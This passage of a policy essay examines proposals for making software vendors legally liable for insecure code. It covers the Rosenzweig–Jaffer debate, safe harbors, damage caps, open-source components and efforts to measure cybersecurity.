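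Products liability would not help most victims of insecure software either. *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* notes that the economic loss rule also bars claims for lost productivity and interrupted business under products liability.

### Judges, juries and opportunistic lawsuits

Jaffer thought it "crazy" to have an old federal judge work out what secure software requires, and thought juries would be worse. If there had to be liability, he wanted to limit it to wilful misconduct.

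Both men could cite *Patco*. An expert helped the appeals judges understand how the bank had undermined its own system, testifying that all her other clients using the same product had added manual reviews or some other safeguard. But a magistrate judge and a district judge had considered the same evidence and found the bank's security reasonable. That disagreement would not reassure a vendor that wants to know in advance how much testing is enough.

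Jaffer's alternative, a wilful misconduct standard, would be more predictable, mainly because vendors would hardly ever lose. Patco would probably have recovered nothing under it, since nobody at Ocean Bank meant to help the thieves. Even Jaffer agreed that liability was better and more adaptable than regulation, though he didn't think it was very adaptable.

Brandon Pugh, who directed cybersecurity policy at Rosenzweig's former think tank, the R Street Institute, warns in its *Software liability* that people could exploit a badly designed liability system for money. Because the facts of a breach are often messy, they could sue good and bad companies alike. But a negligence standard should protect careful vendors, and Sharma told The Record that the car industry had not been "litigated out of existence".

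But a careful vendor still has to pay its lawyers. Rosenzweig made this point in The New Republic when he explained why People's United settled. The bank might have won, he wrote, but winning after a long trial is very different from winning early and cheaply. The same pressure could make a vendor pay to end a weak claim, so his account of *Patco* supports Pugh's objection.

### Publishing how software is made

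Steven Lipner, who created Microsoft's secure development programme, agrees that vendors are better placed than users to fix software. But in *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024), he argues that lawsuits are the wrong way to make them do it. He expects an "avalanche" of claims because even the best software contains unknown flaws, and he thinks lawyers and expert witnesses would take money that vendors could have spent on security.

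Lipner would instead build on a 2021 executive order under which companies selling software to the government had to attest that they followed secure development practices. A company that lied could face penalties under the False Claims Act or lose federal business, and the government could audit vendors whose products had suspicious patterns of flaws. Lipner would also make vendors publish detailed descriptions of how they develop software. Customers could then compare these descriptions, and independent researchers could check whether the flaws they found were consistent with them.

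This would help buyers who cannot judge a product's security. It would do much less about the externality and would not compensate anyone. Dempsey also finds the government's attestation form too weak, since it asks vendors to encrypt sensitive data only "to the extent practicable". He would have vendors attest that their products lack certain well-known flaws, and make them liable if a product had one that they could have eliminated. Lipner's plan also depends on the government staying interested. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the general attestation requirement and left the matter to individual agencies.

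### Damages that could bankrupt a vendor

Musser argues that if a court finds a vendor careless, the damages could destroy even a large company. Every customer has the same code, so one flaw can harm all of them at once. The losses then spread to people who never used the software, such as passengers on grounded flights. A few companies often dominate the market, so bankrupting one could leave everybody less secure. CrowdStrike, for example, has about 20 percent of the market for software that protects individual machines.

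A cap on damages is the obvious solution, but it is hard to design. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission did not specify whether its cap of 15 percent of annual revenue applied to each plaintiff or to all of them together. If 425 large companies could each recover 15 percent, the vendor could owe almost 64 times its annual revenue. If they had to share a single 15 percent, the first few to win in court might take all of it, so every victim would rush to sue.

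In his law review note, Musser prefers to limit liability by treating software development as a profession, like law, and letting only people with a contract, or something close to one, sue for malpractice. New York's highest court applied a similar limit after a blackout, when it rejected a claim against the power company by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs, because the company's customer was the landlord rather than the tenant.

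This would limit damages, but it would probably exclude many of the people for whom Rosenzweig's argument is strongest, such as a bank's customers.

Another of Musser's suggestions fits Rosenzweig's argument better. A vendor facing ruinous claims could move them into a single mandatory class action, and the court would divide a fixed share of the vendor's annual profits among the victims. Strangers could still recover something, and nobody would gain by suing first. But the vendor would not pay for all the harm it caused, so its incentive to prevent the worst failures would be weaker than Rosenzweig's theory requires.

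### How the forecasts have held up

Rosenzweig's 2013 forecast of a new era had not come true by 2023, when, by his own account, vendors were still escaping liability. At the end of the Federalist Society debate, he predicted that Congress would not pass a liability law in that session or any time soon. He expected courts to begin imposing liability, and some states to do so too over the next five to seven years, which means by some time between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

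He was right about Congress, which had passed no such law by December 2026. The Biden administration never finished its proposal. In late 2024 officials expected to keep gathering views until March 2025, according to The Record, but the administration left office in January. Dempsey wrote a month later that one would normally assume the idea was dead, but he tried to persuade the new administration that software liability would help the United States compete with China. The cybersecurity strategy that the Trump administration published in March 2026 emphasized reducing the burden of regulation more than making vendors pay.

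The states have so far moved mostly in the other direction. By the time of the debate, Ohio, Utah and Connecticut had given some legal protection to companies with good security programmes. In 2024, Tennessee barred class actions over cybersecurity incidents unless the company had committed gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which is close to the standard Jaffer wanted. In 2025, Texas limited the damages that small businesses could face. These laws mainly protect companies that suffer breaches, but they suggest that state legislators are more worried about too many lawsuits than too few.

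The courts have given Rosenzweig a little more support. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in Georgia over the faulty update of July 2024, which Delta said had cost it about $500 million. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Unlike the defendants in *Patco* and *Lone Star*, CrowdStrike is a software vendor. But the ruling came at an early stage, as in *Lone Star*, and gross negligence is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Delta was also CrowdStrike's customer, so a win would not establish that people who are not a vendor's customers can recover damages.

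Both men expected more activity abroad, and the European Union has since adopted liability rules and security regulation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and imposes strict liability for defects, as the law blog barnoldlaw (2024) describes. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, for injury, damage to property or the loss of personal files, so a European airline in Delta's position could not use the directive to recover its lost business. The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the act's requirements, as adopted, take effect in December 2027.

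## Safe harbors, small firms and open-source code

Under a negligence rule, a vendor cannot be sure in advance how much care a court will demand. A safe harbor removes much of that uncertainty by specifying which practices are enough.

Suppose a product's flaws would cost its users $10 million a year. Following the listed practices would cost the vendor $3 million and reduce the losses to $4 million. If the vendor would otherwise have to pay the full $10 million, it will follow the list, and its users will bear the remaining $4 million. Then a new testing tool comes out that costs $1 million and would prevent another $2 million of losses. The tool is worth buying, but the vendor has no legal reason to buy it until somebody adds it to the list. Under plain negligence, a court could find the vendor careless for not using it.

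In *Shields Up For Software*, law teachers Bambauer and Teplinsky (2023) warn that a safe harbor's requirements could become a ceiling in this way. They also expect most vendors to treat the requirements as the real standard of care, because few would risk going without the safe harbor's protection. This gives some support to Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, which objects that the White House was in essence proposing to tell people how to write code. Formally, though, a vendor could ignore the requirements and defend its own methods in court.

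### How quickly the list goes out of date

In the Federalist Society's 2023 debate, Rosenzweig called a safe harbor "a critical component of any liability system" and also the hardest part to implement. He said NIST takes three years to update its frameworks, so a company that follows its cybersecurity framework, a general guide to protecting an organisation's systems, is 18 to 36 months behind the best current thinking. He suspected that standards for secure coding change more slowly, every one to six months instead of every few weeks. Even at that pace, best practice would change at least six times between NIST updates.

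NIST has updated the SSDF more slowly than Rosenzweig assumed. It released version 1.1 in February 2022, and according to its *Secure Software Development Framework* page, the first draft of version 1.2 followed in December 2025. In between, it published a supplement on generative AI.

However, Rosenzweig may have exaggerated how quickly good advice becomes outdated. Isles and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Enterprise Cybersecurity Measurement*, argued that attackers can easily change their internet addresses but find it much harder to change their basic techniques. They thought a company might need to update its model of the threats it faces only once a year, or after a major incident.

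The SSDF also stays current partly because it is vague. In a podcast interview, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), Dempsey complained that the framework asks developers to follow "appropriate" secure coding practices and lets them decide what is appropriate. A vendor can then justify weak precautions by understating its risks, and a court could not use such general advice to tell a careful vendor from a careless one. A precise rule, such as a required encryption method, gives vendors certainty only until attackers learn to defeat that method.

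Jaffer cared more about certainty. If there had to be liability, he wanted "bulletproof" protection for any company that complied with NIST's framework for secure development. As a lawyer for the House Intelligence Committee, he had worked on a bill to protect companies that shared information about cyber threats. Congress narrowed the protection before passing the law in 2015, and he thought this had made companies less likely to use it.

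A safe harbor that gave complete protection could remove liability in one of Rosenzweig's own examples, the Hafnium attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software. He cited them as a case where users bore losses that the vendor should perhaps have paid for. CyberScoop's *Can a White House initiative compel tech companies to write safer code?* reports that Chinese state-backed hackers used four Exchange flaws against perhaps 30,000 targets. It adds that Microsoft would, at least in theory, escape liability if it could show it had followed the safe harbor's standards. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any organisation with a mature security programme will almost certainly meet the SSDF already. If he is right, a safe harbor based on the SSDF would give many large vendors immunity without requiring them to change their practices.

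In late 2024, The Record mentioned an existing process, government attestation, as one possible way for companies to qualify for a safe harbor. The White House budget office dropped the attestation requirement in January 2026, saying the process had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Lipner's main complaint was that the attestation covered only some of the SSDF's practices.

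The safe harbor also creates a problem for Rosenzweig's preference for courts. Jaffer said slow frameworks were a good reason to keep the government out, and Rosenzweig replied that they were a reason to choose liability over regulation. But somebody has to write the safe harbor and keep it current, probably a federal agency, so his alternative to regulation would depend on the kind of institution he considers too slow.

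### Two designs that mix lists with judgment

Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability*, proposes a minimum standard for the product and a safe harbor based on how the vendor made it. The minimum would come from a catalogue of common coding weaknesses kept by the non-profit MITRE, which had 934 entries in early 2024. Dempsey would have CISA pick out the entries concrete enough for a legal rule, such as default passwords. A vendor whose product had one of these weaknesses would be liable almost automatically, but only if an attacker exploited it and caused damage.

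A list of known mistakes should go out of date more slowly than a list of good practices. Dempsey estimated that close to half the entries on MITRE's list of the most frequently exploited weaknesses had appeared in every edition since 2019.

For flaws not on the list, a court would ask whether the vendor had rejected a reasonable, safer design. The safe harbor would protect a vendor from liability for flaws that were hard to detect if it had followed sound development practices. These might include fuzz testing (feeding a program random inputs to see whether it breaks) and recording where each component came from. Dempsey thinks the SSDF could supply some of these practices but needs to be more specific. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who has argued for software liability for more than 20 years, welcomed the proposal in *On Software Liabilities*.

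One of Schneier's readers, Robert Thau, replied that understanding a type of defect does not mean that anyone can find every instance of it. This is a serious objection to Dempsey's view that the minimum standard should include buffer overflows, which he says developers know how to avoid. A vendor that missed a single overflow in a large program would in effect face strict liability, however carefully it had tested. That might push vendors towards safer programming languages, but it is harsher than the "reasonable man" standard Rosenzweig defended.

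Bambauer and Teplinsky would keep negligence as the general rule but add a list of worst practices and a list of best practices. Vendors would be automatically liable for the worst practices, such as shipping a product with an administrator password that nobody can change. They would be immune if they followed the best practices, such as encrypting sensitive data with a strong cipher, but only for the parts of the product where they did so. For old code, automatic liability would begin after three years, and regulators could allow up to two more in cases of hardship. Their example is cash machine software written in COBOL, a language that few programmers still know.

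CISA would update both lists every year and could add a dangerous practice in an emergency. That would be much faster than NIST, though slower than the one to six months Rosenzweig has in mind. The yearly schedule also seems optimistic, since NIST took nearly four years to draft a revision of voluntary guidance, and companies would lobby much harder over a list that determined whether people could sue them. Dempsey expects the industry to try to weaken his list too.

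### One vendor under three rules

An invented example helps compare these designs with plain negligence. The comparison is not Rosenzweig's, and he does not appear to have commented on either design.

Suppose a vendor sells billing software to clinics, and Congress has removed disclaimers and the economic loss rule as obstacles to liability. The vendor tests its code thoroughly and encrypts patients' records. But its new product has a support account with a password that nobody can change. It also lets any clerk download every patient's record, although a limit would have cost little to add. The tests missed a timing error that appears only when two rare events coincide. Thieves exploit each flaw in a separate attack.

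| Flaw | Negligence alone | Dempsey | Bambauer and Teplinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed password | Almost certainly liable, but the victim must prove carelessness | Automatically liable | Automatically liable |
| Unlimited downloads | Depends on whether a careful vendor would have set a limit | Depends on whether a limit was a reasonable alternative | Same as negligence, unless one of the lists covers downloads |
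| Rare timing error | Probably not liable, but must pay for a defence | Immune if its development practices met the standard | Immune only if it followed a listed practice covering that part of the code |

The lists mainly make the password case easier to decide. They help little in the download case, where a court would still have to judge what was reasonable, so vendors would still face much of the uncertainty they complain about.

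The two designs differ most on the timing error. Under Dempsey's design, good development practices can protect the vendor from liability for a flaw that nobody foresaw, although the victim could still argue that the flaw was not hard to detect. Bambauer and Teplinsky's design offers less protection, because a list is unlikely to include a practice aimed at an unforeseen flaw. The vendor would have to defend a negligence claim.

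The vendor would also have to show that it had done what it said. Bambauer and Teplinsky would at first let vendors choose between certifying themselves and paying for an outside inspection. They hope customers would see that choice as a sign of how secure the product is. If self-certification proved unreliable, government auditors could take over.

### Small firms

Rosenzweig said that what counts as reasonable would depend on a company's capabilities, so he would expect less of small companies, just as a small business can have a less robust data security programme than Marriott. He admitted that this was one reason to prefer regulation, since a regulator could simply exempt companies below a certain size or revenue.

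This fits poorly with his economic argument, because the harm a flaw does depends on who uses the software, not on how many people wrote it. Linkos Group was not a large company, but hackers used its software to spread the very costly NotPetya malware. A small vendor may also be the only party able to fix its code, which would make it the least-cost avoider.

Anjana Rajan, a White House cybersecurity official, suggested a criterion that fits Rosenzweig's argument better. According to CyberScoop, she said a company's liability should depend on its importance to the software ecosystem. A start-up that rents computing from Amazon Web Services, for example, should be able to expect Amazon's product to be secure.

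Bambauer and Teplinsky would instead cap the damages that small firms could owe, except for software used exclusively or primarily in critical infrastructure. They would also subsidise compliance costs for the first three years. A cap would leave some victims uncompensated, but unlike a lower standard of care, it would not excuse small firms from basic precautions.

### Open-source components

Rosenzweig said that most open-source code ends up inside some other product, so he would hold the company that sells the product responsible. A reasonable vendor, in his view, would keep a software bill of materials, which is a list of the open-source components it uses. It would also check that the components were not full of vulnerabilities and that Russian trolls had not secretly taken over the projects behind them. Jaffer asked how a company with three or four coders could discover that Russian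 state hackers had taken over a component. Rosenzweig called this "a bit of a red herring" and changed the subject to AI.

Rosenzweig could have answered that checking components for known vulnerabilities takes far less work than detecting a skilled infiltrator. Public databases list known vulnerabilities, so even a small company can look up its components. Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology told CyberScoop that shipping software with known-vulnerable components is "no longer acceptable". Detecting a skilled infiltrator may be beyond any small company, and if so, a negligence rule would not require it.

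Under that answer, some victims would recover nothing. Rosenzweig's own example of Log4j, an open-source component that programs use to keep logs, shows the problem. A vendor that included Log4j before anyone had reported its flaw in 2021 had no report of the flaw to look up. A list of components would have helped the vendor find and repair its affected products afterwards, but would not have prevented the first attacks.

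Rosenzweig acknowledged that people run the Linux operating system directly, without a vendor building it into another product. He did not say who should be responsible for flaws in software used this way.

### Products built on GPT-4

Rosenzweig turned to the example of a four-person company building a product on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that sometimes hallucinated, or presented invented information as fact. He said that a company that did not account for this was being irresponsible. Jaffer replied that if such companies were liable, they would all be calling their lawyers and innovation would stop. Rosenzweig said the answer was easy, because the company could disclose that its product included GPT-4 and sometimes hallucinated. Jaffer agreed at once, saying this was "just a standard shrink wrap disclaimer". Rosenzweig said only that it would have to be more prominent.

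Jaffer had the stronger argument here, because Rosenzweig's case begins with the problem of vendors using licence terms to escape liability, and he had just allowed a vendor to escape it by using a notice.

Rosenzweig could have said that a warning gives the user something to act on, whereas a disclaimer only shifts the loss. A lawyer who knows that a program invents court cases can check each citation, probably for less than it would cost the vendor to prevent the errors, which would make the lawyer the least-cost avoider. But a buyer can do little with a warning that software may have security flaws, and the buyer's own customers never see it. He did say that disclosure was probably the right answer "in this context", which leaves room for treating insecure code differently.

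### Measuring security

A liability system would also need insurance, which Rosenzweig described in the debate as its "end result". If insurers charged careless companies more, they would reward good security without the government setting requirements. But he said insurers could not yet price the risk properly, because they had no good way to tell which of two companies was more secure.

Rosenzweig had worked on this problem at the R Street Institute, but he does not appear to have published anything there about vendor liability. After the 2023 strategy came out, R Street's Brandon Pugh urged the government to "tread carefully" on the issue, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Lawmakers split over new national cyber strategy*.

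In *Preliminary Observations on the Utility of Measuring Cybersecurity*, written when he began the project, Rosenzweig (2019) reported that the people he had consulted disagreed about whether there was a problem. Large technology companies said they already had good measures but would not share them, partly because they feared that public measures would lead to regulation. Some academics and security professionals thought measurement was impossible because attackers adapt too quickly. Many of those who had to choose security products wanted better measures but did not know how anyone would create them. Rosenzweig doubted that measurement was impossible, noting that there are very good figures on credit card fraud even though thieves are inventive.

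There were already many methods for measuring cybersecurity. Rosenzweig (2019), in *Resources for Measuring Cybersecurity*, announced a bibliography of several dozen publications on the subject, compiled by his colleague Kathryn Waldron. But experts still could not quantify the value of even a standard precaution such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Everyone agreed that it was good. "But we can't tell you how good," Rosenzweig said in R Street Institute's *RSA Experts Call for New Cybersecurity Stats, Reporting Law*.

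Isles and Rosenzweig proposed a way to score a company's defences. The company would identify the groups most likely to attack it and look up their techniques in MITRE's public catalogue. It would then simulate those techniques on its own systems to see which its defences blocked or detected. A serious technique might count for 12 points and a minor one for 3, and the results would produce an overall score, like a credit score. They acknowledged that this would require expert assessors and confidential data, and would suit large companies best. They suggested that insurers consider a pilot project.

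The score would measure how well an operator protects itself, so it would be more useful for insuring Colonial Pipeline than for insuring a software vendor. A vendor's insurer would need to estimate how many serious flaws the code had and how much damage they could do to all its users.

Data on past losses would help with the second part. In a paper for the R Street Institute (2021), Sofia Lesmes and Rosenzweig urged Congress to create a Bureau of Cyber Statistics, as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had recommended. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reported that a lack of uniform data on attacks was still hindering policy. In 2025 the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* called for a single federal body to collect and publish figures on the harm.

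Courts can sometimes decide cases without such figures. The appeals judges in *Patco* didn't need them because they had an expert's account of what other users of the same security product did. Writing a safe harbor is harder because it means deciding for a whole industry which practices deserve immunity. Without knowing how much each practice reduces losses, the drafters could easily protect vendors for expensive practices that do little good.

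The worst security practices are easier to identify than the ones good enough to earn immunity. Rosenzweig wrote in 2019 that an internet-connected device with the fixed password "123456" is insecure "by any measure". Congress could therefore make vendors liable for a short list of such flaws before anyone has worked out the standard for immunity.
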